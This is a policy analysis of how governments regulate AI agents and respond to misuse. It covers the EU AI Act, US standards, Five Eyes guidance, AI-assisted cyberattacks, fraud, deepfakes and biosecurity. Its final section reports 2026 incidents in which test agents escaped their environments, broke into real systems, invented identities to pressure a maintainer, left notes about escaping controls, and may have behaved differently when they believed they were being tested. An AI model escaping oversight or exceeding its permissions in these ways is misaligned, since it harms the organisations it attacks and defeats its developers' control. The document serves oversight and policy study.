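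Robustness is more relevant, but the Act's examples of it are backup systems and fail-safe plans. These help if a component breaks, but an agent can do harm while every component works. A backup would not have stopped the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that Gardhouse and colleagues mention. Researchers found that these algorithms had raised margins at drivers' expense by learning not to undercut one another.

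Article 9 is more promising because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. However, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. Deployers have to do little more about a system's performance than keep logs and monitor it. This is the most serious weakness in the Act's treatment of agents, because a deployer could prevent many of the most likely accidents simply by giving the agent less access.

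The rules on human oversight have the same weakness. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand it, override it and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider may leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must appoint competent people, follow the instructions and suspend the system if serious risks appear, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to carry out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that following the instructions includes carrying out these measures, but companies will not know until an authority or a court decides.

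Better-drafted rules would still need people to monitor how agents behave. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. METR, a private organisation, had 30 people working only on evaluating risks, mostly those related to agents. Base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office was about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit.

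### American standards

The US has no equivalent statute. Its work on agents consists of questions, drafts and voluntary guidelines, mostly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

CAISI began in January 2026 by asking companies and researchers for evidence. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents that outsiders attack, models with planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. CAISI asked how to limit an agent's access, monitor the agent and undo its actions. It did not want comments on criminals who use agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the request focuses on making legitimate agents safer.

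In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed that AI agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters thought existing cybersecurity principles were still relevant but needed adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. Their support for standards is not surprising, since they chose to write to a standards body.

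In February CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises "voluntary guidelines", which no company has to follow, and lists wide adoption and American dominance among its aims. Voluntary standards can still become binding in practice, for instance if large customers write them into contracts or a court uses them to decide what a careful company would have done.

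The most concrete work is on agent identity, and it is slow. In February, NIST published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an account from the digital identity conference Identiverse. NIST has since released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes a "potential" project and invites more feedback. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term.) A separate draft that classifies attacks on agents is open for comment until 18 December 2026, according to NIST (2026).

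One American document deals directly with agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (It refers to CAISI by a new name, CAISSI.) It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break through its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker, so a hijacked agent does not count. The practices range from technical controls and monitoring to shutting the agent down and notifying the government. They apply during training and testing, which the EU's Act largely leaves out.

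### The Five Eyes, Singapore and China

The most detailed government advice for organisations that use agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May 2026. It was written jointly by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises that, until security practices mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

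The agencies describe five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents, and difficulty in working out who or what caused an outcome. They illustrate most of these risks with invented cases. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies also warn that an agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

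The Five Eyes guidance is not binding, and many companies already ignore its central advice to start with low-risk tasks, for example by giving coding agents access to live databases. It is also in tension with NIST's initiative, which promotes rapid adoption, while two other American agencies signed the guidance urging caution. The two approaches are compatible if adoption starts with small tasks and expands as evidence builds up, which is roughly what the guidance recommends.

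Singapore's January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is more supportive of adoption. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make specific people accountable for it, put technical controls in place and give users enough information to use it responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but existing law still applies to a company whose agent does damage.

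China issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents in May 2026. Chinese authorities generally use such opinions to set a direction for officials and industry, and enforce it through other regulations and standards. A company that offers a generative agent to the public in mainland China is still bound mainly by laws such as the Interim Measures.

### What the main proposals would have to achieve

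The same few controls appear in most of these documents. They are sensible, but each depends on details that governments have yet to settle.

Agent identity means an agent has its own credentials instead of borrowing a person's login. The Five Eyes agencies want each agent to have unique cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and they want systems to refuse unlisted agents. One company can do this for its own agents fairly easily. On the open internet, websites would have to recognise identities issued by other companies, which requires common standards. Each identity would also have to be traceable to a person or firm responsible for the agent and any sub-agents it creates.

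Even then, an identity shows only who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent is safe. A thief who steals the keys also gets the trust that goes with them. Criminals who run their own agents will not register them honestly, so identity helps against them only if websites turn away unidentified agents. That would also shut out harmless agents, including those of people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

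Activity logs should let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, what information it had and who gave the instruction. The agent must not be able to alter them. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore advise requiring human approval for any request to delete logs.

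Long tasks also produce huge, repetitive logs, and if several firms are involved, each may hold only a fragment. A record of an agent's actions is more reliable evidence than its own explanations. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may differ from the reasoning that shaped its behaviour. A complete log of a personal assistant's activity would also contain much of its user's private life, so any law requiring one would have to specify who may read it and for how long.

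Limited permissions are the most useful of these controls, because they work even if nobody understands why the agent went wrong. An agent should have only the access its task needs, and should lose it when the task ends. A narrower access token would have protected PocketOS whatever the model did. Systems should also check permission before each sensitive action. The Five Eyes agencies describe a customer support agent whose access was checked only at start-up, which let an attacker later use the agent to reach accounts and refunds.

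Narrow permissions reduce the convenience that people buy agents for. Permissions that are reasonable individually can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send email outside the company can leak those files.

Finally, people need a way to stop an agent. An automatic kill switch works only if its designers foresaw the events that should trigger it, and a rollback works only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend an email. A manual stop may also come too late, as it would have for PocketOS. Any sub-agents and scheduled tasks that the agent had already started would have to be stopped too.

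It is safer to require approval before an agent takes actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The Five Eyes agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Approval works only if the person giving it understands the request and has time to refuse, and someone who has to approve two hundred actions a day will soon stop reading them.

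## What do governments do about criminals and hostile states that use AI?

Governments deal with misuse mainly by prosecuting offenders, helping likely targets defend themselves, and placing duties on the platforms and suppliers that offenders need. They can't rely on the controls described so far, which are for people who want their agents to behave safely. Criminals don't share that aim, and a foreign intelligence service will not follow voluntary guidance from the country it is attacking.

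### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations prevent and handle cyberattacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers use programs that let an AI model carry out a break-in as an agent, which security professionals originally designed to test defences. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC says attacks have risen because these programs are widely available and attackers can run them on cheap open models or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

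In the US, the FBI issued an alert on 13 November about one such program, ARTEX. On 5 December it widened the warning to the whole class of tools, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI described campaigns since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not say who was responsible or announce any arrests. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), so this is misuse rather than agents acting against their operators' intentions.

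Neither agency said how many attacks it had seen, though CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" ones. Japan has better figures, because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous financial year.

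These figures count reports rather than attacks, and a single break-in at a cloud provider may require several of its customers to file reports. The figure of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population, so it counts many people more than once. On the other hand, the data leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The surge is real, but the evidence is weakest on AI's role, and nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI tools, and a company that has just discovered a breach may not know what the attacker used.

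The NCSC thinks the attackers are exploiting known kinds of weakness, and it says that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. But carelessness is now riskier, because an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

This reassuring judgement covers only the attacks that the NCSC knows about. The agency points out that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that future ones may not be. Its sample would miss quieter attacks. The situation is also changing quickly. When the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By December the agency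 had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

For decades, many organisations have ignored advice to improve their basic security. A small hospital may know that its software is out of date but have nobody to update it. Governments have therefore begun to offer defenders more than advice.

### Giving defenders a head start

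The main new idea is to let defenders use the strongest models before attackers can, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 White House order that set up the voluntary review of new models, lets developers and officials jointly choose "trusted partners" who get early access to a model and are meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to make security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

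The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the results and distribute fixes. Without one, ten companies might scan the same popular program and each send its overworked maintainers a report of the same flaw. The administration launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, according to *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026).

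Two British government pilot projects have used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the programme would expand. The number is impressive, but the government has not said how many of the flaws were serious or how many an ordinary scanner would have caught. The government is also considering whether to strengthen its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

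Companies also run similar schemes. BT, the British telecoms company, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Such schemes start with large organisations, which have the staff to use a powerful model well. The NCSC worries most about organisations that fail to take basic security measures, and these will mostly benefit indirectly, when a supplier repairs the software they use.

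A software repair protects a system only after someone installs it. Horne said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Early access helps defenders only to the extent that they can repair flaws before attackers catch up. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

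The FBI recommends a more modest kind of automation, in which basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating a system, happens automatically and staff review the decision afterwards. But it recommends that a person approve payments before they are made. This makes sense, because a company can reconnect a system it isolated by mistake, but it may never recover a payment.

Prosecution plays a smaller part. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud when offenders use AI. But according to Martin, the FBI has warned that ARTEX's users include state-sponsored groups, which domestic courts can rarely reach.

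### Fraud

AI-enabled fraud is also mostly an old crime that AI makes cheaper to commit, and existing law was enough to imprison the man who faked a streamer's voice. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission decided that the restrictions on automated calls also cover AI-generated voices, so a company generally needs consent before making such a call. Legitimate businesses will comply, but people who are already committing fraud have little reason to avoid a second offence.

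Measures aimed at the companies that fraudsters depend on look more promising. In September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on changing its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. One concern is that platforms' advertising systems may help scammers. A system that learns who is likely to click will, unless someone stops it, learn who is likely to fall for a fake investment.

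Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so both have a reason to question unusual payments and close accounts that criminals use to collect money. The rule applies whether the fraudster used a cloned voice or their own, and no one has to prove that AI was involved. It does not cover cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, so criminals will probably steer victims towards those.

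Banks that have to refund fraud victims will delay more legitimate payments, and some customers may take less care if they expect a refund. But for the family-distress call, a bank that holds a large transfer for an hour could do more good than any safeguard in the voice-cloning software, because that gives the parent time to telephone the child.

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated intimate image or video of a real person. Unlike money lost to fraud, the harm can't be undone with a refund, and copies may keep circulating for years.

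The main US law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must remove copies too, as the FTC explains in a notice republished in Hays Post's *FTC: Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026).

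The FTC enforces the removal rule. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), which directs victims to a special complaints site. Victims have to discover the image, report it to the platform, wait two days and then complain to the FTC if the platform hasn't removed it. If classmates are passing round a fake picture of a pupil, the whole school may have seen it before the deadline.

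Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticise the law for the opposite reason. The law gives the person who posted an image no right of appeal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A cautious platform will delete first, so people could misuse the process to remove pictures they merely dislike. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal offence but had serious doubts about the removal rules. Both objections are reasonable, and an appeals procedure that leaves the image offline while someone checks the complaint would answer much of the free-speech groups' objection without making victims wait longer.

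### The Grok case

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built by X's sister company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real women into sexualised images. Some of the images showed children. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so the same group of companies both made and distributed them.

Several governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later and then ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened a case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Britain also brought into force an offence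 of creating an intimate image without consent, or asking someone to create one. Earlier law mostly dealt with sharing such images.

X first limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse. In mid-January it said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The quick change suggests xAI could have included the restriction from the beginning. The threat of losing whole national markets probably mattered more than a possible fine, because a country can block a service in a day, while an investigation usually takes many months. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after the company promised better safeguards.

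The Take It Down Act was of limited use in January. Its criminal part applied to people who published the images, but its 48-hour removal rule did not take effect until four months later. The removal rule also generally doesn't cover an app that makes an image and sends it privately to the user who asked for it.

The US government continued to work with xAI despite the scandal. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in January that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February, had signed a testing agreement with the federal government by May and was one of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September.

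xAI has also fought back in court. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, which alters a picture so that a person appears undressed, and in July 2026 xAI sued to have the law blocked as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for the company or for such apps, but thinks that Minnesota wrote the law so broadly that xAI has a good case. A ban on a tool is harder to draft than a ban on publishing a particular image, because most image software can do many harmless things as well. If Minnesota loses, other states may be left with laws that apply only after someone has made the picture.

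### Biological misuse

Fraud and hacking already have many victims, but with biological weapons, governments are trying to prevent an attack that may be very unlikely in any given year but could kill enormous numbers of people. Much of the concern comes from tests of AI models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon.

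Someone who wants to build a pathogen from a genetic sequence normally needs physical DNA as well as advice, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff ask questions or refuse the order. Biosecurity specialists value this screening so highly because it applies whether the customer got the idea from a closed AI model, an open one or a book.

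The rules are weaker than that support would suggest. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but screening costs money, and a company that skips it can deliver faster and charge less. The Biden administration's 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, this time with real enforcement. It also called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, because each company sees only its own orders.

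A condition on federal funding does not bind private buyers who receive none, and that probably includes anyone planning an attack. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed making screening compulsory for suppliers generally. The European Commission had proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

Screening must also keep up with AI. Researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that some screening software missed. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of the altered versions. This is a good reason to make standards easy to revise, since a statute that fixed one screening method would soon be out of date. Even updated screening can't stop someone who obtains a dangerous organism from nature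 or from a laboratory's stocks. It would still be odd to leave screening optional, because few measures in AI policy cost so little and hardly any have had support from both of the last two administrations.

### Models that developers cannot control

The developer of a closed model can intervene when criminals use it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. xAI could also change which images Grok would generate for every user.

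None of this is possible once people have downloaded a model, and withdrawing the model does not remove existing copies. ARTEX is software for directing a model, not a model itself, but it shows how little a withdrawal may achieve. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The program clearly kept spreading, though the count does not measure crime because some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

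A government could try to forbid developers from publishing the weights of very capable models. That would harm researchers, small companies and defenders, who use open models too. A hospital, for example, may prefer a model that it can run without sending patients' records to anybody. A national ban would also not affect models published abroad or stop the illegal resale of access to closed models, which the NCSC mentions alongside open models as a cause of the autumn attacks.

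The alternative is to act on something an offender needs besides the model. A fraudster has to receive the money, and someone who wants to humiliate a former partner usually wants other people to see the picture. Banks and platforms can interfere at those points, and DNA suppliers can do the same when someone tries to make a biological weapon. Hacking is the hardest case because the attacker may need nothing except an internet connection and a badly protected target, so governments have little choice but to make targets more secure. This makes early access for defenders more valuable, since open models tend to acquire the abilities of closed ones after a delay, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

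One safeguard does stay with a model after its release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on dangerous biology from the text used to train a set of small models. The removal did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and extensive attempts to retrain them did not restore the missing knowledge. The models could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method would be less effective for an agent that can search the web. It also suits biology much better than hacking, because a model without detailed knowledge of pathogens is still useful to nearly everyone, while one that cannot recognise a security flaw would be bad at programming.

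## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

During 2026, several AI companies reported that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had meant them to attack real targets. In the misuse cases described so far, by contrast, governments had a known or suspected offender. Officials mostly began by sending letters and asking questions. From October they increasingly used legal powers, but by early December no government had announced a fine for any of the break-ins.

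### The incidents

| When it happened | Whose model | Outcome | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents | 30 July to 9 September |
| May | OpenAI | Thousands of agents posted on a German wiki that they had permission only to read | 4 September |
| 18 June | OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 24 September |
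| July | OpenAI | Hundreds of agents attacked the Hugging Face platform | July |
| July | Anthropic, in a test by AISI | An agent submitted malicious code to a real software project | Full account in October |

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and code for other developers. California later sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

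Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered other companies' systems. The office of U.S. Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, points out that OpenAI's models broke out, whereas an outside vendor had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company blamed the models as well as the faulty set-up. It judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

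Meta has also disclosed such a case, according to Lieu's office. Google confirmed one in September, when The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

The total number of break-ins is uncertain. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but some of those incidents may not have involved breaking into anyone's system. OpenAI is also still reviewing its agents' past activity on the internet and has found attempted intrusions at several other sites, including some belonging to the US government, according to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

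### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

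OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while searching billions of past test and training runs. It told the Australian government 30 days after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November.

OpenAI's security team ended the delay on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The team offered a briefing and supporting evidence. No legal deadline or official demand appears to have prompted the email. Staff at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

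That address would have been a normal choice for an independent researcher who had noticed a weakness in a government website, but OpenAI's own agent had already used the weakness to get in. The company also had better contacts. Stone cites a commercial directory that puts OpenAI's Australian workforce at roughly 75, and in July the company had hired a firm with four registered lobbyists. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the company notified the government. Marles has said he doesn't know what Altman knew at the time.

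The government was slow too. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw existed. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. By then, some officials were worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. An earlier email from OpenAI, in August, would have helped, but if the AI agent had been stealing patients' records, taking more than a week to alert the rest of the government would still have lost valuable time.

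Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI agent's breach of a Services Australia portal on 24 September, about fourteen weeks after it happened. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal held non-sensitive information such as spending statistics, and the government did not believe that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. Investigators had found no wider compromise of Services Australia's network, but the inquiry was still under way, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems.

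Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. The breach also strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. None of these steps compelled OpenAI to do anything, so Australia relied on the company's cooperation.

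Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI could show investigators what instructions the agent had received and where else it had gone. The response also cost public money. Stone asked officials how much staff time it had taken and what other work it had delayed, but nobody could tell him.

### Requests for cooperation

American officials reacted sooner, though at first they too had little power to compel answers. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its evidence about the Hugging Face attack, Mack (2026) reported on 3 August in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They wanted all records, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

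A letter like this does not oblige a company to hand anything over, so the attorneys general were relying partly on cooperation and partly on the threat of legal action. The letter warns the company that a lawsuit may follow, and American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after such a warning. It was a useful early step because a company can easily delete an agent's logs, and nobody outside the company could reconstruct them.

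On 10 August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI (29 signatures) and Anthropic (22 signatures). The lawmakers asked how the agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them, whether the agents had evaded OpenAI's safety controls, and what protocols Anthropic had introduced since. They also called for hearings. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI agents* cites a Reuters report that monitoring systems were off during some earlier OpenAI tests.

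Members of Congress cannot force a company to answer a letter. Committees can issue subpoenas, but Republicans controlled the House committees in August. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so some of the signers may soon be able to demand documents and testimony if the replies were unsatisfactory.

Members of Congress also introduced at least one bill in response. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes Washington's response, by then two months old, as slow. The bill would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for organisations that deploy agents. These could help a company like PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted the company's database. They would be less relevant to the summer's incidents,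 because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models in OpenAI's own research environment, not products a customer had deployed carelessly.

In early October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must immediately report and repair such incidents. It was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to report these incidents to the federal government, so for now compliance probably depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

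The British government was itself involved, because one of the incidents happened in a test by AISI. The institute had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and the agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted, and it replayed the scenario to find out what had gone wrong. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real.

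AISI and Anthropic each published an account of the failure, though no British AI statute required either to do so. The Cabinet Office's expanded search for flaws in government systems, announced in October, places no duty on the companies whose agents might attack those systems.

### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and formal questions

California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The subpoena legally required OpenAI to produce evidence, so the state no longer depended on voluntary cooperation, but it was still dissatisfied with the result. Bonta says OpenAI supplied a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused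 to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims. The suit seeks civil penalties and an injunction. Even if the state wins neither, the suit could be valuable because it gives both sides more ways to obtain documents and question witnesses.

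On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and can precede a lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop: The FTC demanded documents from AI giants*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency also planned to make senior executives testify. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

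The request for marketing materials reflects the limits of the FTC's authority, which covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers but not AI safety in general. The agency would probably find it easier to show that a company had exaggerated its security to paying customers than to punish it for what an experimental agent did to Hugging Face.

The European Commission moved from cooperation with OpenAI to compulsion in about a month. OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki, where the agents posted about 18,000 messages. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission was monitoring the situation closely and was in close contact with the company.

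By 9 October the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had decided the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, and described them as part of the office's enforcement of the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers.

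Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission would have to show that the companies had violated the AI Act to fine them over the break-ins.

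### Models used only inside companies

The Commission may have difficulty making such a case because the AI Act exempts research and the agents broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and the lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, disagree about how far it reaches. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The developer of a powerful model has to assess its risks before selling it in the EU, so that argument is stronger if a company later released the same model or a closely related one than if the model was experimental and never offered to anyone.

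The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three incidents happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The companies' duties under the Act had already applied for a year by then, but a company facing a large fine would also have good reason to argue in court that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier incidents.

The gap is serious because developers often run models with fewer safeguards internally than in public. California complains that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models. Some tests legitimately require this, since researchers need to know what a model can do when nothing restrains it. But a law focused on released products can then miss a model when it is most dangerous. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, which are better than nothing, but Services Australia would not have learned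 from them that an agent had entered its portal.

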